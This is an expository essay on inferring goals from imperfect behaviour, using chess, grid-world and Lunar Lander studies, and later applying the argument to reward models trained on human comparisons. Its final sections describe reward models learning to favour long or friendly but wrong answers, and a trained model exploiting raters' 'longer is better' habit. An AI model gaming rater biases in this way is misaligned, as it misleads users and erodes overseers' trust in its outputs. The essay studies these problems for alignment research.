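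In the Boltzmann model for chess, if we know each move's chances of leading to a win and to a draw, the curvature of the average log-probability is β² times the variance of the drawing chances, with each move weighted by its probability of being played. We learn a lot about d from a position where some moves are drawish and others are sharp, and nothing from one where every move is equally likely to draw.

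In the missed-win example, c is only about 0.17 if d can be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem then allows a squared error of up to 4.9, which is uninformative because d can't be wrong by more than 1. The actual squared error is 0.18. The theorem guarantees an estimate within 0.1 of the truth only if the divergence is below about 0.0008, so the model's prediction that the player takes the draw 7.6 per cent of the time would have to be right to within about one percentage point. In the London games of 1883, the fitted Boltzmann model was three points out on second-best moves alone.

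### Do the assumptions hold in chess?

Chess often violates strong log-concavity. The assumption requires the curve to bend in every position, but the curve is flat when a player has only one legal move, because the player will make that move whatever a draw is worth. This violation is harmless because the argument above only requires the curve to bend on average.

Moves that keep options open are a more serious problem. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw d and a loss 0, and that after a quiet move the player can still choose between forcing a draw and taking a gamble that wins 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. The quiet move is worth d or 0.6, whichever is larger. The alternative is a line that wins 30 per cent of the time, draws 60 per cent and loses 10 per cent, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.6d. The quiet move is better if d is below 0.5 or above 0.75, but not in between. An observer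 who repeatedly sees the player choose it can't tell whether the player puts a low or a high value on draws. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best choice for low and high rewards but not for intermediate ones.

They also assume that only one goal fits the data best. They call this assumption rather strong and set identifiability aside. In chess, the assumption is reasonable if d is the only unknown and the record includes many choices between safe and risky moves, but much less so if the observer also wants to know how much the player values each piece, quick wins or an exciting game.

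### The experiments with simulated and human errors

Hong and colleagues tested whether their bound was a good guide in practice. In three small grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or make a longer, more dangerous trip to a goal worth 3. Each step had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything about the world except the goal's value, which she had to choose from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future, but the observer wrongly assumed they were rational apart from random noise. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

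The theory gives much weaker guarantees for these biases than the experiments suggest. For a person who cares too little about the future, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a formula that contains 1 / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. If the true factor is 0.97 and the observer assumes 0.98, the bound is in the hundreds, whereas even the missed-win example has a divergence of only 0.41.

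The researchers also used human play in *Lunar Lander*, where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The hidden goal was the pad's horizontal position, which the observer chose from 32 options. The researchers trained a network to imitate ten players as a group, using their flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. An observer who assumes skilled flying could easily misread such a flight as an attempt to land somewhere else.

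The researchers then improved the observer's model in stages by mixing near-perfect flying with increasing amounts of the network's imitation of the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model came closer to the human policy, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred goal.

This is good news, but the final model was the human policy itself, which an observer who doesn't know the goal wouldn't have. A real theory of error might predict actions better without inferring the goal any more accurately. In the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that best predicted actions inferred an almost worthless goal. Their result is consistent with the stability theorem, because that method learned the error model and the goal together, while the theorem applies to an error model fixed in advance.

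### Knowing the kind of mistake

The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest how much an observer gains by assuming the right kind of error. The paper simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and Boltzmann noise, in 20 small random tasks. The observer had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. When the observer knew the bias exactly, the irrational person revealed more about their goal than a rational one for seven of the eight kinds, at least at some settings of the bias.

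In a driving simulation, drivers' goals were easier to infer when they planned less far ahead. The observer assigned probabilities to four candidate goals and received a penalty of −ln p, where p was the probability it gave the true goal. A blind guess has an average penalty of 1.39. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the average was 1.38, because they merged into traffic in the same way whatever their goal was. It fell to 0.69 when they planned only three steps ahead, because they swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they didn't.

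Treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational gave much worse results than modelling their bias correctly. It could even leave the observer further from the truth than she was before seeing their behaviour. For example, suppose the missed-win player's observer initially considers d = 0.5 and d = 0.9 equally likely, then sees ten choices, of which six are wins and four are draws. Under her Boltzmann model, the odds become about 57 to 1 in favour of 0.9, and the probability she gives to the true value, 0.5, drops from 50 per cent to less than 2.

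The researchers also found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who used the Boltzmann model. We can check this for the missed win. Suppose the player doesn't notice the win 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5 and d = 0.5. He then takes the draw 40 per cent of the time in total. The table shows what an observer would infer if she allowed for oversights but got their frequency wrong.

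| Assumed rate of oversights | Inferred value of a draw |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain Boltzmann model) | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.64 |
| 35% (correct) | 0.50 |
| 38% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0, the lowest value allowed |

Allowing for some oversights improves the estimate, but overestimating their rate by five percentage points distorts the estimate more than underestimating the rate by 20. Only the draws the player chooses knowingly carry information about d, and they make up about 5 per cent of his decisions. If he took the draw only when he overlooked the win, his choices would be the same for every d below 1, and even a perfect error model couldn't identify d.

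An observer therefore needs an independent estimate of how often players overlook a move in each kind of position. The endgame studies suggest that a single average isn't enough, because the chance of finding a winning move varies greatly with its difficulty.

### Moves the player never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) treats oversights as cases where the observer is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

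The researchers simulated different versions of this mistake. A person crossed a grid containing lava, choosing the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's goal while assuming a different set. They measured *regret*, or how much worse the robot then performed than if it had known the right set. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot thinks the person considered | Average regret |
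|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the real ones and others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the real ones and others | 2.06 |

The mistake hardly mattered on average if the person had considered the best route. In the bottom row it was sometimes disastrous, with regret reaching nearly 25. There, the person's choice could be the worst route on the robot's list, and the robot then inferred the opposite of the true goal, that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

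Most of the sets were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural limitation. A person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This difference produced a regret of 0.67.

In chess, an observer who compares each move with all the legal alternatives can't end up in the bottom row, because the player must have chosen from those moves. A missed win belongs in the row above. But analysts often save time by comparing a move only with an engine's top few choices. If a player considers three natural moves and picks the one the engine ranks fifth, that move may be the worst on the analyst's list of five, and the analyst would have evidence that the player wants to lose. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of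 options, which seems sensible here, although it doesn't solve the missed win.

### Which errors leave the goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between the person and the model an observer can tolerate with unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model meets this standard for every possible goal if and only if the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. The stronger standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, and the only mistake it allows is a wrong β. An observer who assumes that people never make mistakes can't tolerate any difference between the person and the model under either standard.

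The missed-win player satisfies the weaker condition because he finds the win more than half the time, so the observer correctly infers that he prefers a win to a draw. If he missed it 60 per cent of the time, she would calculate that a draw was worth 1.08 and conclude that he preferred drawing. Real players sometimes fail the condition. In Regan's later model, an inferior move is the most likely choice in 10 to 20 per cent of positions.

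The weaker standard also applies only to situations in which the observer watched the person. Skalse and Abate show that, even if the error model is exactly right, none of the usual models guarantees that the inferred goal will identify the best policies once the consequences of actions change. That is why the observer's correct ranking of win and draw doesn't help her when the player is offered a 70 per cent chance of winning.

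A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, which is harmless unless the observer fixes the scale in advance. Suppose a player has a β of 10 and values a draw at 0.5, but the observer assumes a β of 5. If the observer fixes a win at 1 and a loss at 0 and sees only choices between winning and drawing, she calculates that the player values a draw at 0. The rules of chess suggest this scale, so an observer who adopts it has to get β right.

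*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bound on the effect of a wrong β. By the observer's standard, the person's behaviour falls short of what the observer expects by an amount that grows at most with the square of the relative error in β. The bound is therefore 25 times as large for an error of 50 per cent as for one of 10 per cent.

### Why Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic

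Under these standards, two reward functions either agree or disagree, no matter how small the error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore introduced a measure of the distance between them. It removes everything from each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies, scales what remains to the same length and takes half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 for two goals that rank all policies identically and 1 for two opposite goals.

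By this measure, small errors can be very harmful even with a finite list of actions. Skalse and Abate prove that if an error model changes smoothly with the goal, as the Boltzmann model does, two nearly opposite goals can produce nearly the same behaviour. The simplest case is a weak preference. At β = 5, a player who values a win 0.01 more than a draw chooses the win 51.2 per cent of the time, and a player with the opposite preference chooses it 48.8 per cent of the time. A model error of a few percentage points could reverse the inferred preference.

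They also prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. This is because some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour. Suppose a program gives an agent a bonus for reaching a promising position and takes it back when the agent leaves, adjusted for the delay. The agent has no reason to act differently, however large the bonus is. But somebody who assumes a slightly different discount factor will think the bonus and the deduction don't quite cancel. If the bonus is very large, the remainder can outweigh the real goal.

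A wrong assumption about the consequences of actions is just as dangerous. The rules of chess determine what each move does to the board, as Narayanan and colleagues note, but for a player the consequences of a move also include the opponent's reply. An observer who assumes perfect replies will misread a player who sets a trap expecting a human opponent to fall into it.

An observer can infer people's goals despite their false beliefs if it models those beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers two people who have the same goal for a robot but different beliefs about how best to reach it. They choose between short stretches of the robot's behaviour, and each judges a stretch by its rewards plus how promising its final position seems. An observer can recover their shared reward function from these choices even though some of their beliefs are wrong, provided it is right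 about how they judge the stretches.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting goal, which most real problems don't have, and for leaving it unclear when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring errors by the ordinary distance between reward functions. By that measure, two opposite goals are very close if their rewards are small, and two identical goals can be far apart if one has its rewards scaled up.

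Much of the disagreement comes from how many goals each side allows. Hong and colleagues' experiments have a single unknown number, while Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that a shorter list of candidate goals could remove some of their negative results, provided the true goal is on it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the exact conditions for the Boltzmann model without restricting the candidate goals.

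Chess can fit either description. If an observer wants to know only what a draw is worth, she has one unknown number, and a nearly correct error model should give a nearly correct answer. But the available error models aren't nearly correct. If she also allows rewards for material, style or speed, the pessimistic results become more relevant, because many different combinations of these rewards lead to similar play.

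In poker, the inferred payoffs can also change greatly with a tiny change in play. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who assumes that both players are exactly in equilibrium. Under that assumption, a bet that a player never makes may be far worse than the alternatives, but if he makes it once in a million hands, it must be exactly as good as they are, because a player in equilibrium never uses an inferior action. No realistic record could distinguish these two players, yet they imply very different payoffs. Allowing for play that is only close to equilibrium makes the problem solvable, but the closer the play has to be, the more data the observer needs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a quantal response equilibrium and a linear formula for the rewards,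 which is enough to identify them, but the answer then depends on the Boltzmann model again.

### A test with the goal hidden

The theorems don't show how large these errors are for real players. Researchers could measure them in a game, where they can give players a goal, hide it from a program and have the program infer it. *Human irrationality* explains why studies of real people seldom test inferences against a known goal. Experimenters usually have no independent way to know what somebody wants, so they may never notice if their assumptions about people's mistakes are wrong.

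The test would start with games played for different goals. The Bilbao rule makes a draw worth a third of a win, while d is close to 1 for a player who needs only a draw to win a tournament. Recruiting volunteers and randomly assigning how much each earns for a draw would be better, because players who enter Bilbao events may differ from other players in more than the scoring they play under. Collecting enough games shouldn't be difficult. If β is 5 and the drawing chances of the moves in a typical position have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 4,400 positions would be enough to estimate d with a standard error of 0.03.

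The records should include everything the player knew, such as the time left and the tournament standings. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that without this information, good decisions can look like errors and lead to misleading inferred rewards. They look for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the decisions optimal. The games should also come from a fairly short period, because players improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human mistakes in reward inference assumed that a person's policy stays the same.

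Next, the researchers would list candidate goals. These could include every value of d from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, plus decoys such as wanting to lose, keep the queen or finish quickly. Without decoys, a program could be wrong only about the value of a draw.

The researchers would then compare several error models. These could include the Boltzmann model with engine values, the same model with human values, a model in which oversights depend on difficulty, and a model of limited search. Each has to predict how a player would choose under every candidate goal, so a network that only imitates ordinary games can't be used. The engine values must also give the chances of winning and drawing separately, since a single expected score already assumes that d is 0.5. The researchers would fit each model to the same players' ordinary games and then keep its parameters fixed. Otherwise, a change of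 goal could show up as a change in β.

A method without an explicit error model could also compete. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. They prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, no method can do better. The method would need training games with many different goals, and the test players would have to make the same kinds of mistakes as the training players.

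The simplest measure of success is the difference between the inferred d and the true one. The researchers should also calculate how much a player who followed the inferred goal would lose, as measured by the true goal. They should compare both figures with those for an observer who ignores the games, because an observer using a wrong error model can do worse.

Finally, each program would predict choices in new situations where the candidate goals imply different choices, such as draw offers with clearly stated winning chances. This step is essential because the observer in the missed-win example predicts the original positions perfectly and goes wrong only when the choice changes.

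No published study seems to have carried out the whole test on human game records. The following studies of human behaviour come closest.

| Study | Whose behaviour | Known goal | How the researchers checked the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A network imitating 10 players of Lunar Lander | Landing on a pad whose position the observer doesn't know | Directly against the position of the pad |
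| *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Two expert players of a browser game | One point for each target | By using it to coach other players |
| Kim and colleagues | 52 people crossing a road and 47 overtaking cars, in simulations | The score in each task | Mainly against the rewards that another method inferred |

Only Hong and colleagues measured how far the inferred goal was from the true one, and they used a network's imitation of the players instead of the players' own flights. The rewards in the coaching study improved other players' results, but those rewards may describe the experts' technique instead of their goal.

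Kim and colleagues' results are weak evidence that inference can recover people's goal rather than just reproduce their behaviour. In the road-crossing task, players earned points for moving forward. The researchers divided the situations into ten kinds, by the part of the road and how close the cars were. In six of them, people stood still more often than they walked forward, but the inferred rewards favoured walking forward in all ten. This agrees with the scoring, but it tests only the direction of one preference, not its size. Both tasks had published scoring rules and the behavioural data are public, so comparing the inferred rewards directly with the score should be fairly easy.

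## The same error model in training AI from human comparisons

AI developers also use people's choices to infer what people want. A common way to train language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This method also needs an error model, and the usual one is also used in chess.

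### The Boltzmann model with two options

The usual model has the same formula as Tesauro's backgammon network. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is an answer's score. With only two options, the Boltzmann model gives A a probability of e^(β × r(A)) / (e^(β × r(A)) + e^(β × r(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by e^(β × r(A)) and setting β to 1 produces the Bradley–Terry formula. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate reward model, but its derivation starts from the same formula.

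As with chess moves, only the difference in value matters, so raters should be equally accurate about any two pairs with the same difference in quality, even if one pair is short greetings and the other is legal memos with a mistake on page six. If raters are right 90 per cent of the time about the greetings and 75 per cent about the memos, the fitted difference is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, for the greetings and ln(75/25), or about 1.1, for the memos. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same two percentages to show that doubling a rater's noise is equivalent to halving the difference in quality.

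In the game records, chess players judge some moves less accurately than others of equal value, and raters probably do the same with answers. Their errors would then appear in the reward model as a difference in value, and training would make the AI pursue the mistaken values.

### How accurately raters judge

Raters often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. People who picked their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choices about that often. The raters repeated their choice 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this difference, since choices should be less consistent when the answers are closer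 in quality.

Evidence against the model has to come from differences in difficulty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses, and on one factor only about 9 per cent of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their disagreement could reflect different clinical views as much as mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) avoids that ambiguity by planting errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), annotators' accuracy ranged from about 52 per cent on essay scoring to almost 84 per cent on reading comprehension, and professionally trained language assessors did worse than the researchers expected.

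In the most detailed recent study, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI model to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, being excellent, good or intermediate in matters such as depth and precision. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, took part, and in 1,530 comparisons they chose the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time. Some of their other choices may have been sound, because a model told to write a less good answer doesn't always do so.

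The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of pairs. To separate length from quality, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent answer and replaced the other answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the drop is not necessarily all due to bias. But in the original pairs, the lawyers were right about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64.0 per cent) as when it was largest (65.7 per cent). They seem to have relied on a rule of thumb that longer is better, more than on a judgment of what the extra text added.

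Raters who take longer aren't more reliable on average. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between raters, while re-reading an answer was associated with higher agreement. Raters probably read for longer when the item is difficult, just as chess players move more slowly in difficult positions.

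### Difficulty in games with two options

Chess, Go and poker might be special cases, since they are complicated games with experienced players. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied much simpler games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. In each game, two players each choose between two options, and a table shows how many points each player gets for every combination of choices. They generated 2,416 such games and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. Participants faced a new game and a new opponent each time and saw no results until the end, so they had little chance to learn.

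The researchers used the Boltzmann formula for two options, with each option's value depending on what the player expected the opponent to do. They also trained a neural network to predict the choices directly, and measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each theory achieved.

| Theory | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with no errors | 22% |
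| Same amount of noise in every game, plus aversion to risk | 82% |
| Noise that varies from game to game, plus aversion to risk | 96% |

The last theory also assumes that players think one step further about their opponents, so varying noise doesn't account for the whole gain.

Zhu and colleagues then built an index of complexity from features of the points tables, such as how hard it is to weigh the trade-offs between the options. A given difference in value affected people's choices less in complex games. This was partly because they had fitted the index to the estimated noise, but the pattern held in a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people. These participants also took longer over complex games (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less certain of their choices (0.24).

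These correlations are modest, but the study shows that error also depends on difficulty outside the three games, even when people have just two options and can see both. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) argues that comparisons become noisier when each option is better than the other in some respects. Many pairs of AI answers involve such a tradeoff, as when one is accurate but dull and the other is lively but contains a mistake.

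### From raters' errors to the AI's behaviour

An example shows how these errors get into the reward model. Suppose raters care twice as much about whether an answer is correct as about whether it is friendly, but they notice tone at once and often miss factual mistakes. Suppose also that some pairs of answers differ only in correctness and others only in tone.

| Difference between the answers | True difference in value | Raters who pick the better answer | Difference inferred by the Bradley–Terry model |
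|---|---|---|---|
| One is correct | 2 | 69% | 0.8 |
| One is friendly | 1 | 73% | 1.0 |

Most raters choose correctly in both kinds of pair, yet the inferred values are in the wrong order. An AI trained on these values would prefer a friendly wrong answer to a curt correct one. The stability theorem of Hong and colleagues helps little here, because it guarantees a nearly correct reward only if the error model is nearly correct.

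Real reward models show a similar pattern. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, they often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness, and unreliable raters are a major reason. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or can't evaluate the content may fall back on "longer is better", and the model then learns to exploit that habit. Neither source measures how much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of judging answers and how much from raters actually preferring long ones.

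The last step, from a distorted reward to worse behaviour, has experimental support. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Wu scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of available answers grew. Smaller amounts of corruption were hard to notice, since swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

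Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest differences in score nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those on the 30 per cent with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Errors that cluster in close comparisons could therefore do more harm than the same number of errors elsewhere, though close comparisons aren't necessarily hard to judge.

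Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, used small language models as unreliable raters for mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Training with DPO on the raters' comparisons produced little or no improvement. In the mathematics task, the trained model got worse unless a strong penalty kept it close to its starting point, and that penalty also prevented it from correcting its earlier mistakes.

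### Is rating answers enough like playing chess?

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, just as recognising a good chess move is easier than finding it. Ye and colleagues also tested people under time pressure, giving them one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. The comparisons seemed to stay fairly reliable even though the written answers were poor. But difficulty affects judging too, and it did so even when Salant and Spenkuch's participants only had to judge a highlighted chess move.

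A rater also compares two answers, while a chess player may have thirty legal moves. Nobody can overlook one of two answers on a screen, so the findings about players who miss moves or stop at the first good one don't carry over directly. Raters can still overlook a mistake inside an answer, as the experts in *EduPanel* did more often than not.

Developers can also pool many raters, which removes a lot of noise. The lawyers' individual choices were right only two-thirds of the time, but their combined choices put the three levels of quality in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons in which noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, and reward learning followed much the same trend as without noise. But the simulation used the Bradley–Terry model itself to generate that noise,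 so the assumption in question was true by design.

Pooling can't remove errors that raters share. When the weaker legal answer was longer, the lawyers usually chose it, and adding more lawyers with the same tendency would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain. In the original pairs, the better answer was also longer, which may be partly why pooling worked so well. Pooling also fails in the example of the friendly wrong answer, even if every rater errs independently. A million raters would establish the figures of 69 and 73 per cent more precisely, but the inferred values would still be in the wrong order.

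The hardest objection to rebut is that no engine supplies the true value of an answer. Lawyers who choose the longer memo may value thoroughness, in which case the reward model is right to reward length. Without a known standard, we can't say how much of a learned reward is error. But developers can't rule error out either, and the evidence from planted mistakes and two-option games makes it likely that difficulty has some effect.

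Chess could provide part of the missing test. Researchers could show club players pairs of endgame moves, ask which move is better and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the replies. If the model gave lower values to winning moves that are hard to judge, the tablebase would show that the players' errors had become part of the reward. The size of the effect might differ for essays or legal advice.

### Learning rewards without a fixed error rate

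One remedy is to let β vary. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version with a separate β for each rater, representing that rater's commitment, and *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses one learned for each group of raters with similar values. Neither β depends on how hard a particular pair is to judge.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β separately for each comparison. An AI judge estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a known bias, such as ignoring sample size. The higher that probability, the lower the β and the less the choice counts. The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of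 the time before this training, 1.8 per cent after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6 per cent with a varying β. Other fixed values did no better than 1.8 per cent.

The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each kind of bias. For 21 kinds that it detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points. For four kinds where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. The method therefore needs outside knowledge of which choices are mistakes, and its success with simulated biases doesn't show that it would detect real raters' errors.

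Other methods, including *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025), estimate the strength of a preference from how long the rater takes to choose. The first treats a slow choice as a sign of a weak preference. Response times could make learning more efficient, but people also slow down when a choice is hard, as they did in the complex two-by-two games. If raters need a long time to check which of two answers is correct, a program that treats their slowness as near-indifference would undervalue correctness even more.

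Making the judgment easier may work better. *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback after showing raters the simulated consequences of the AI's advice, and the resulting models led to less regret than models trained on immediate reactions. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what raters believe the AI did, so that a program can interpret their feedback even when those beliefs are wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to make people's choices fit the assumed model. That could reduce misspecification, but if raters still can't see the mistake on page six, their choices won't show how much they care about it.
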